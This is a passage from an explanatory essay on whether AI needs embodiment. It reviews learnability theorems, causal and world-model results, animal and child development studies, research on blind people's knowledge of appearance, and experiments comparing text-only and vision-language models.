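### What a learner can work out from form alone

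Bender and Koller's second thought experiment uses the programming language Java. A model trains on all the correct Java code published on GitHub, and someone then asks it for the output of a program. Bender and Koller say this test is obviously unfair, because nothing in the training data shows what the code makes a computer do.

One objection is that programmers often write checks into their code. A program might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Because programmers usually expect their checks to pass, the text contains clues about what the code does. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this objection. Its learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a correct answer, which is far more help than real text would give.

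They first proved that the learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. In ordinary sums, for example, "2+6" always equals 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals "2+6", then does the same for "8". Both searches stop at the same string, which shows that the two expressions are equivalent. The learner can therefore sort expressions by their values, though it has not learned what eight apples look like.

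The learner can fail when values depend on context. For example, each program in a family might check whether a number *n* is less than a secret number *M*, which may be infinite. The learner asks whether the check is true for *n* = 1, 50 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. *M* could still be 1,001, or it could be infinite. Some larger *n* will always separate the two possibilities, whatever finite set of questions the learner asks, so it can never be sure it has understood the check.

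This limit is real but has little to do with bodies. A learner that could run the programs would see the same "true" each time and would also be unable to rule out a very large *M*. The difficulty disappears if the numbers have a known maximum because, as Merrill and colleagues note, the learner could then halve the range with each question. For numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 questions. Their standard of success also allows no mistakes, and they say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold.

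Researchers could still test the idea on small models and invented languages. Text-trained models should learn expressions with fixed values easily and have more trouble with variables and pronouns, whose values change. If a model that can run programs has the same trouble, the cause is not a lack of grounding.

### Watching and intervening

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which is more directly relevant to action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question about causes: what people observe, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. The theorem shows that answers to one kind generally do not determine the answers to the next.

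Suppose a logbook shows that a machine ran hot with its red lamp on for half of all days, and ran cool with the lamp off for the other half. The lamp may heat the machine, or a heavy workload on half of the days may both heat the machine and turn on the lamp. Both explanations fit the logbook perfectly, and more pages of it would not show which is right. But if someone switches the lamp on by hand every day, the machine will run hot every day under the first explanation and only half of the days under the second.

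*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains that the theorem's exceptions have measure zero, meaning that a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being one. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proves that some information about interventions can remain missing even after infinite observation. It gives this as one reason why training a model to predict need not teach it what interventions do, at least in the worst case.

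*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that researchers often get around this problem by assuming they know which things can directly influence which others. If an engineer knows that no hidden factor affects both the lamp and the machine, and that heat cannot turn on the lamp, the logbook is enough.

The theorem is a much bigger problem for a system that only watches video than for one that reads, because text is full of experiments that other people performed. One sentence such as "I switched the lamp on by hand and the machine stayed cool" rules out the idea that the lamp always heats the machine. Scientific papers, repair manuals and complaints about failed recipes all report what happened after someone did something. A learner that acts can get this kind of evidence by flipping the switch itself, but a body doesn't help with everything, since nobody can move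 the Moon to see what happens to the tides.

A learner that acts can test its own guesses, while one that reads about interventions depends on the writer to have tried the useful experiment and reported it honestly. To find out how much this matters, experimenters could invent a small world and train one model on plain records of events and another on an equal amount of text about interventions. Only the second should reliably predict the results of new interventions. A third learner could choose its own interventions, and any advantage it had over the second would measure the value of acting. The section "Acting, watching and reading in simulated worlds" covers experiments on whether passive learners can pick up active strategies.

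### Why capable agents need a world model

A world model predicts how the world will change, particularly after an action. In 1991 Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must have a world model if it is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

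The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 80% of pushes, and a robot can choose between two goals: opening it more than 70 times in 100 pushes, or opening it 70 times or fewer. A competent robot will choose the first. If the dividing line moves up to 90, it will choose the second. The point where it switches reveals how often the door opens, even if the robot's designers never gave it an explicit model of doors.

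Richens and colleagues also show how accurate the model must be. If an event has probability *P*, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

*n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and *δ* measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For the door, if the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 19 percentage points for goals of 11 steps and 6 points for goals of 101 steps. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action does not need to contain a world model.

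The proof applies to finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to worlds the agent can observe only partly and to less general agents.

The theorem supports LeCun's view that capable systems need world models, but it doesn't establish where those models must come from. Richens and colleagues trained their test agent on records of random actions in a world with 20 states, so it never chose its actions while learning. In principle, an agent could also get its world model from books. But if text leaves out important facts about the physical world, an agent that learned from text should do worse as physical tasks get longer, even if it handles single steps well. Experimenters could test this by giving the agent tasks of increasing length and using either-or choices to identify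 which probabilities it has wrong.

The experiments should also change the rules of the world during the test. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can reach new goals in a familiar world without knowing which of two linked things causes the other. Coping with a changed world requires more causal knowledge, so it is a harder test of what a learner has understood.

### What nobody writes down

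People with bodies wrote the training text, so a language model gets embodied experience second-hand. So although humans learned about the world by acting, it does not follow that every later learner must.

Supporters of embodied learning answer that writers leave out what every reader already knows from having a body. A recipe writer may say to knead dough until it is smooth, but will not describe how the dough pushes back against the hand. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such unspoken know-how "tacit knowledge". In *AGI is Not Multimodal*, Spiegel quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who warned that people who take language as the model for thought "lose sight of the tacit embodied understanding" beneath it. Spiegel thinks that adding images and other kinds of data to a language model will not fix this, and that interaction has to come first.

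In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) consider the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To carry it out, a robot must know whether it can reach the cup and how to grip it without breaking it. They argue that humans gain this knowledge by interacting with the world, and that language builds on it. Vision-language-action models usually learn in the reverse order.

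A fact that nobody states can still leave traces in text. Few writers mention that a dropped cup falls down, but their characters sweep the pieces off the floor. Learning that dropped cups fall down would help a model predict such passages. Text contains far fewer traces of exactly how hard to grip a paper cup without crushing it. Some tacit knowledge is therefore harder to learn from reading than the rest, and the embodied camp's answer is more convincing for skilled movement than for general facts about objects. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) similarly argues that language data are enough for structural knowledge, but that acting in the world also requires motor skills.

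Language-first developers can accept this as long as the experience they add later is small compared with the amount needed to learn everything by acting. If Pezzulo and colleagues are right about the order, a learner that acts first and then reads should outperform one that reads first and then acts, given the same budget. If the learner that reads first needs only a few hours of practice to catch up, it was mostly missing motor skill.

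## People and animals who lack a sense or cannot move themselves

Nobody can raise a child on text alone, but some people grow up without sight or without being able to crawl or walk, and experimenters have raised animals with very limited experience. If these people or animals still acquire an ability, the missing experience was not necessary for it. A failure to acquire it is harder to interpret, because growing up without one kind of experience usually changes other things too.

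### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals must move themselves in order to learn to use their eyes. They raised kittens in the dark and gave them light only inside a drum with striped walls. The procedure had four steps:

1. The experimenters attached two kittens to opposite ends of a bar that turned around a central post.
2. One kitten wore a harness and could walk on the floor. The other rode in a basket and could not walk.
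3. When the first kitten walked or turned, a mechanical linkage moved the basket in the same way, so the stripes went past both kittens' eyes in much the same pattern.
4. After repeated sessions of three hours a day, the experimenters tested each kitten separately.

The kitten in the basket was a yoked control, a passive learner that receives the sensations produced by an active learner's movements. Both kittens had seen the same things, so any difference between them could not be due to what they saw.

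The best-known test used a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow step on one side and what looks like a long drop on the other. A sheet of glass over the drop keeps the animal safe. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive ones showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. The passive kittens also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. Their eyes could follow a moving object, so they were not blind, and they passed the tests after two days of walking freely in a lit room.

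Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop this kind of visual skill. In a 1970 follow-up, Hein's group covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other. This ruled out timidity or poor health as the reason the passive kittens had failed.

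The kittens in Held and Hein's baskets may have failed because they were bored and paid less attention. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues tested other passive kittens, which could not walk either. Those that watched toy cars race round a track learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side, whereas those that had a similar amount of light but nothing interesting to look at did not.

Riding passively may also do harm. Hein's group found that kittens allowed to walk only after a period of riding took longer to learn a simple visual response than kittens that had always walked. A kitten riding in a basket learns that kicking its legs doesn't affect what it sees, and it may have to unlearn this later. The two kittens also weren't fully matched, because only the active one felt the floor under its feet.

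Held's group found a similar pattern in adults. People who look through a prism that shifts everything sideways miss when they reach for things, but they improve with practice. In a 1958 experiment they improved if they moved their own hand, but not if an experimenter moved it. They also adapted after walking, but not after riding in a wheelchair, even when they controlled the wheelchair. Several other laboratories found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s most researchers in the field thought that moving oneself helps but is not essential.

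That conclusion fits the efficiency claim better than the necessity claim. Even if Held was right, his experiments tested the use of sight to guide movement, a skill for which we would expect practice at moving to matter. They did not test reasoning or language. Software allows a more exact yoked control, because a passive program can receive every input that an active one did. The section "Acting, watching and reading in simulated worlds" covers experiments of this kind.

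### Babies who crawl early

Some babies crawl months before others, so researchers can compare babies of the same age who have and haven't started crawling. The developmental psychologist Joseph Campos argued that crawling changes how babies understand space.

Much of the evidence comes from a hiding game. An adult hides a toy in place A several times and lets the baby find it, then hides it in place B while the baby watches. Young babies often keep searching in A, and most stop making this mistake at around 12 months. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014) review the studies in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*. At eight and a half months, babies who could crawl or had used a wheeled baby-walker did better than babies who had never moved around by themselves. At seven and a half months, babies with less than four weeks' experience of moving around did no better than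 those with none.

Early crawlers may have brains that mature faster. The baby-walker results make this less likely, but parents chose which babies got a walker. Campos and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 by randomly choosing which babies would learn to drive a small motorised cart before they could crawl. These babies became warier of heights than the others. This is good evidence that moving around causes the change, although wariness of heights, like the kittens' skill, is closely tied to movement.

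The advantage of crawling or walking early may not last. Oudgenoeg-Paz and her colleagues found that how much children had explored predicted their spatial memory at four and six, but the age at which they began to crawl or walk did not. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that late starters catch up, but they also cite a study in which people who had moved around earlier as babies had better visual and spatial memory well into adulthood.

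### Children who never crawl or walk

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Without treatment, children with type 2, the intermediate form, can usually sit but never crawl or walk. If moving around were necessary for understanding space, these children should have serious difficulty understanding it.

James Rivière, Roger Lécuyer and colleagues tested this in three small studies of children aged between about 20 months and three years. None of the children with the disease had even driven a motorised wheelchair. In the first study, an experimenter hid an object under one of several cups on a tray and turned the tray halfway round. Twelve children with the disease found the object as well as healthy children of the same age did. In the second, 14 children with the disease did better than 14 healthy children at working out where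 an object had gone after it moved out of sight. In the third, 12 French-speaking children with the disease understood words for spatial relations as well as healthy children did and used them better, especially "in front of" and "behind".

The first result is the weakest of the three. Comparing two groups of 12 detects a true difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in five, so the study could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage. The other two results are harder to dismiss because the children with the disease did better.

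This is fairly strong evidence that children can learn about space without moving around, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without acting. These children could turn their heads, look where they wanted, reach for cups and get adults to move things for them. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that they may have obtained through language the information that other children get by exploring. A child who says "put it behind the box" and watches an adult do so is acting to change what she sees, even though the adult moves the object.

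A later review, *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026), covered 23 studies and found that general intelligence was mostly normal in types 2 and 3 of the disease. In one study of 57 children with these types, 83% had a normal or above-average IQ and only 3% had an intellectual disability. Language was more of a problem than Rivière's results would suggest. In another study, 16 children with types 1, 2 and 3 had an average IQ of 102, but 73% had a spoken-language disorder.

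Children with type 1, the most severe of these forms, cannot sit up by themselves unless treatment helps them. In one group of 20, nearly all of whom had symptoms before treatment, 11 scored below 85 on tests where the average is 100, while three scored above 115. The children who move least have the most difficulties, which could support the embodied view, but could also be because the disease reduces a protein that the brain uses as well. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* leaves open whether the lack of this protein lowers IQ directly or whether weak muscles do so by limiting exploration. Many of the tests also require children to point, speak or handle objects, so the scores may underestimate what a very weak child knows.

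Studies of adults conflict. Gnazzo and colleagues describe a study of 31 adults with types 2 and 3 in which those with weaker muscles did better on tests of planning and mental control. In another study, of 22 adults with type 3, those who could walk did better. The severe cases are therefore poor evidence that general intelligence needs a body, and the three who scored above 115 are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of that claim.

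### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow without understanding what colour is. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested what people born blind know about how things look.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, by one feature at a time. The blind participants read the cards in Braille. The researchers calculated how closely the two groups' piles matched, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They also asked the sighted participants to describe their piles, and scored the consistency of the descriptions as the chance that two words picked at random from them are the same.

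| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, although it is the easiest of the three to put into words. They should have done best on it if they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

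The blind participants' answers support this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Just over half said sharks have scales, as most fish do, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too small to see easily.

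The poor result on colour has two other possible explanations. One is that sighted people rarely mention the colours of animals because their listeners already know them, as the argument about tacit knowledge in the previous section would predict. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about animal colours, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argued that what sighted people say is of little help in learning them. The other explanation, Locke's, is that blind people have felt round and long things, so words for shapes connect to something they have experienced, while words for colours do not. If he was right, a text-only model might do worse than blind people on shape, because it has no sense of touch.

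Bedny's group then looked at colour more closely, comparing 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same colour, and two books to have different colours.

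The participants also imagined an island whose people used unfamiliar objects, such as green gems that supplied power. Both groups made similar guesses about whether the next object of the same kind would have the same colour. No one could have remembered the answer, because the objects did not exist. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concluded that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it, which is nearly the reverse of what Locke expected.

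In a more recent experiment, which included a language model, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 man-made things was likely to have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*). Bright colours serve a purpose in half of these things, such as fairy-tale books, but not in the other half, such as instruction manuals. Individual blind people's answers correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind people often reasoned from what the maker wanted, such as to catch a child's attention with colours.

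OpenAI's GPT-4, in a version that Hauptman and colleagues describe as text-only, also gave higher numbers for things that are meant to be colourful. Its answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Its explanations were less informative than theirs. It justified its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", although it had presumably seen none, so it was probably copying how sighted people write.

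Sighted people tend to judge red as heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had been blind from early in life did the same, but less strongly.

These studies are good evidence that people can learn a lot about the visible world without seeing it, which supports the language-first view. But they do not show that intelligence does not need a body, because blind people walk around, handle things and hear the results of what they do.

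### Chicks and their digital twins

The psychologist Justin Wood controls early experience much more closely by raising newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only objects are those shown on two computer screens. Chicks imprint, which means they become attached to the first prominent moving thing they see and try to stay near it, so an experimenter can find out what a chick recognises without training it.

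In a study Wood published in 2013, each chick spent its first week with a single virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, Wood showed the object from new angles on one screen and a different object on the other, and recorded which screen the chick stayed near. The chicks could recognise their object from angles they had never seen. A later experiment showed that they learned this less well if the object's appearance changed in jumps instead of smoothly, so the order of the images mattered as well as their content.

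Wood's group then built virtual copies of the chambers to give artificial systems the same visual input as the chicks. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained neural networks on the recordings without labels. The networks learned by treating images close together in time as related, and they learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. This counts against the common belief that such networks always need far more data than animals do, at least for this task.

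In another study from the same year, Pak, Lee, Wood and Wood let artificial agents move around the virtual chamber on their own and rewarded them for satisfying a form of curiosity. The agents came to prefer the familiar object, much as chicks do. But most agents recognised it only from familiar angles, while nearly all the chicks also recognised it from new ones.

The networks that only watched therefore did better than the agents that acted. This does not show that passive learning is better, because the networks and agents used different learning methods and took different tests. The researchers tested the networks by training a simple classifier on their internal representations, whereas the agents, like the chicks, had to show what they recognised by where they went. The recordings also came from a moving viewpoint, so the networks benefited from movement they did not control. The section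 "Small models trained from scratch with and without sight" describes models trained on video from cameras worn by children.

### Why these learners are poor stand-ins for machines

A newly hatched chick can walk, peck and imprint. These abilities evolved, so an experimenter who controls everything the chick sees does not control what it starts with. People also seem to start with considerable built-in structure. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that people born blind, like sighted people, have brain areas specialised for thinking about living things, even though the two groups judge the similarity of birds and mammals differently. Some of this specialisation may be innate, or language and the other senses may be enough to produce it. A network that starts from random numbers inherits no such structure, so it might need experience that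 a child does not.

Brains also adapt to a missing sense. In people born blind, parts of the brain that normally process vision respond to language instead. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests that this may help explain evidence that blind people understand complicated sentences better than sighted people do. Blind and sighted people therefore differ in how their brains work as well as in the data they receive. An experimenter can, however, remove images from a model's training data without changing the model's design.

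Other senses make up for some of what is missing. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people had to convey words by gesture alone. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people do not usually handle, but not for objects they could pick up and use. Parents and teachers also help by describing things and putting them within a child's reach.

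No natural case closely resembles a text-only model. Even a child who can neither see nor walk must hear or feel language to learn it, and usually learns it from people who respond to what the child does.

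## What text-trained models know about sights, sounds and touch

A language model trained only on text is closer than any person to a learner without senses or a body. Researchers can measure what such a model gets wrong about sights, sounds and touch. They can then add images to its training and measure how much its answers improve and how much data that takes.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* gives the reason for the first step. If a text-only model and a grounded one show no measurable difference, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters for the questions under study. The second step matters more for language-first learning, because its supporters already expect some gaps and need them to be easy to fill.

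### Rating words

Psychologists have asked large groups of people to rate thousands of words. For example, people might rate how pleasant "flower" is, how easy a flower is to imagine, or how much they experience flowers by smelling them or using their legs. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gave nearly the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared the models' ratings of 4,442 words with people's. A correlation of 1 would mean a model ranked the words in the same order as the average person, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated.

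| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ratings that mention no sense or body part (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Eleven ratings of senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Movement of the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The group later added two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and published the larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). This version separates the senses from movement. To account for disagreement among people, the researchers tested, for each rating, whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the ratings on which they found no such shortfall.

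| Model | Non-sensory | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

Movement was the weakest area overall. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write about movements less often, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body, but the ratings are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

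Xu and colleagues also think that training on images helped. They treat GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 as trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images as well. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the ratings most closely related to sight, and how closely a rating relates to sight accounts for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains. For Gemini's gains over PaLM 2, the figure is only 26%. But the companies changed much more than the image training between models, and they published few details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may explain much of GPT-4's improvement.

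A more basic weakness of ratings as a test of grounding is that a model can produce them from word statistics. If "thunder" often appears near "loud" and "heard", a high rating for hearing is a safe guess. The researchers' question allows this because it is about how much "human beings" experience each thing. They had first asked how much the models themselves experienced it, but the models replied that they had no body.

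A low score does not prove that a model needs senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' own ratings. The extra data consisted of words and numbers, so the models improved without seeing or touching anything.

### Later models and a harder task

Newer models do better at rating words. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a similar task with 751 nouns and 14 ratings. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.87. Larger models generally scored higher. In the two smaller models the paper examined most closely, agreement with people on sensory ratings was still well below the human level.

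Chlapanis and colleagues also gave the models an open-ended task, asking for four properties or situations associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal associations. The researchers could then check whether answers from models and people fell into the same categories for the same words.

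The models' answers mostly did not match people's. No model had a correlation with people above 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions and inner states, and their answers were much more like one another's than like people's.

This shows that a model can have information about experience without using it as people do. It is weaker evidence that lacking a body causes the difference. Models were somewhat closer to people before the training that turns them into chatbots, so part of the difference comes from how companies want chatbots to answer. Training on images did not close the gap. A model that associates "justice" with "law" more readily than with a feeling of anger may still reason well about justice.

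### Adding sight to a text model

Comparing a text model with a VLM built from it is a cleaner way to measure the value of images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, as part of a test of 30 models. They wrote 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions that people should be able to answer by imagining an experience. One asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another asks whether your elbows are above or below your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

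| Text model | Score | Version with images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% |

Adding images raised the score by 2.3 percentage points on average. This may overstate the effect of sight, because the model with images in each pair also had extra training on questions and instructions. By comparison, increasing the Qwen2 text models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) raised their score by about 13 points.

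Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study, scored 69%, while a group of graduate students scored 86%. The model trailed only on the visual questions, where it scored 60% and the students 85%. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, it scored 92%, slightly above the students' 88%, although it takes in only text and images.

The questions help explain this result, which seems odd for a model that had seen images. Models generally did better on colour and had the most trouble with questions that required mentally transforming a shape, such as working out which way the opening of a "7" faces after a 45-degree turn. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor spatial reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge about particular things. The questions about taste and smell mostly required comparisons between familiar foods, which are easier to learn from text.

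After a little extra training on some of the questions, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, improved from 58% to 79% on others. This closed about three-quarters of its gap with people without any new sensory experience, though it still scored 67% on the spatial questions, against 91% for people. The same method did not significantly improve the Qwen2 models. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. The comparison within each pair of models is less likely to become outdated. It showed that still images, added in the usual way, taught these models little about physical experience that they had not already learned from text.

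### Which text prepares a model to see

Researchers can also ask the reverse question, which is how much training on text helps a model that later receives images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, ran more than 100 controlled experiments at Meta to find out. Most of them followed the same steps:

1. Train a language model from scratch on text alone. The models had between 340 million and 13 billion parameters.
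2. Attach a vision encoder, a network that has already learned to turn pictures into lists of numbers. Train a small connecting network on 1 million captioned images.
3. Train the combined model on 3.5 million examples of questions and instructions, of which about 2 million include an image.
4. Test it on 16 sets of questions about images. These cover general questions, school and university subjects, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" problems such as counting objects or judging positions in space.

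If the researchers keep the last three steps fixed and change only the text in the first, any difference in the final score must come from the text or from chance. In one series they trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters each, giving each model 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as law, literature, food, code or web pages. The models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or text about the arts or food did best on the vision-centric problems.

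Han and colleagues then tested the effects of two kinds of text separately. They used another language model to label passages that contain reasoning (in code, mathematics or science) and passages that describe the visible world, and varied the share of each from 0% to 100%. Visual ability kept improving until reasoning made up about three-quarters of the text. A small amount of text describing the visible world was crucial, but the benefit of adding more soon levelled off.

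The best mixture in a further search had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. These exact proportions deserve little weight because average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and several mixtures came within 0.2 points of the best. Han and colleagues also used the same random seed throughout, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary by chance.

The broader trend is more convincing because it also appeared with two other vision encoders. On problems that need reasoning, all three combined models improved in nearly the same way as the share of reasoning text grew. Perception was less consistent and depended more on the encoder and on the image examples in the third step. When the researchers removed the examples that train perception, scores fell most on reading text and on general questions. Among the 16 sources, varied web pages gave the best results for perception,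 especially for spotting small objects.

Han and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned from text carries over to images. They also asked the models to explain their answers and had another model judge the explanations. As the training text went from no code to all code, the proportion of explanations judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to 9.5%. This fits their conclusion, but more than 90% of the explanations were still judged unsound. The average explanation also became six times longer, possibly only because the models had picked up the step-by-step style of code.

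Finally, they trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One was given the mixture of data that had worked best for language in the smaller experiments, and the other was given more code and mathematics. The second scored 38.6% on images, against 37.3% for the first, and did slightly better on language.

These results favour language-first learning, at least for visual reasoning. Text provided a useful foundation, and a few million examples with images were enough to connect it to sight. However, the vision encoder had already been trained on a very large number of images, and a fair comparison of training budgets would include them. Han and colleagues also warn that models can answer some visual questions from the wording alone. They used only still images, so the experiments didn't test whether learning from text prepares a model to follow events or to act.

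The whole project used 500,000 hours of graphics processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, or one five-thousandth of what Waymo borrowed in September 2026. Most of the individual experiments cost far less.

### Do language and image models organise the world alike?

One possible reason text models adapt to images so readily is that text and image models develop similar internal structures. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow and train on more varied data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, because the hypothesis treats text and images as shadows of the same world.

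If this is right, the choice of data matters much less than LeCun believes, and developers might as well use text, the most convenient kind. The "statistician octopus" in the section on arguments and theorems relied on a similar idea.

These representations are lists of numbers, and lists from two networks may have different lengths, so researchers cannot compare them directly. They compare neighbours instead:

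1. Take 1,024 pictures, each with a caption.
2. For each picture, find the 10 other pictures whose lists are most similar in the image model.
3. For its caption, find the 10 other captions whose lists are most similar in the language model.
4. Count how many of the 10 belong to the same pairs, and average over the whole collection.

If three of the ten match, the overlap is 0.3. Chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models overlapped more with image models, and took this as a sign of convergence.

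*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this agreement between image and language models shows much less than it seems to. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Given a picture of a car, both may choose the only other car in a small collection. In a large one, the image model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car.

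When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between language and image models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between pairs of image models and between pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the fall was not simply due to the measure failing on a larger collection. The overlap between language and image models remained stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which makes the measure a test of broad categories. Both kinds of model group cars with other cars, for example, but arrange the cars within that group differently.

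Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones no longer followed the trend of better models having more overlap. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that poor captions were hiding the trend. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, language models' scores on a general knowledge exam had a correlation of 0.46 with their overlap. With careful descriptions of photographs, the correlation was 0.66, and the overlap itself rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that each caption has its own quirks, and that studies of language and images generally do not correct for this noise.

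The reply and the original criticism are compatible. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours, so they too were measuring agreement on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues had already tried longer captions, and the benefit stopped growing between 100 and 250 words. Herbst and colleagues also found that overlap was not significantly related to mathematics scores, so overlap does not measure general intelligence.

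Partial agreement may be enough for language-first learning. If a text model already groups cars with cars, a developer can connect it to an image model with relatively few examples, as Han and colleagues did. But text alone does not seem to produce the finer arrangement that a robot needs to reach for a cup's handle.

### Adding action to the comparison

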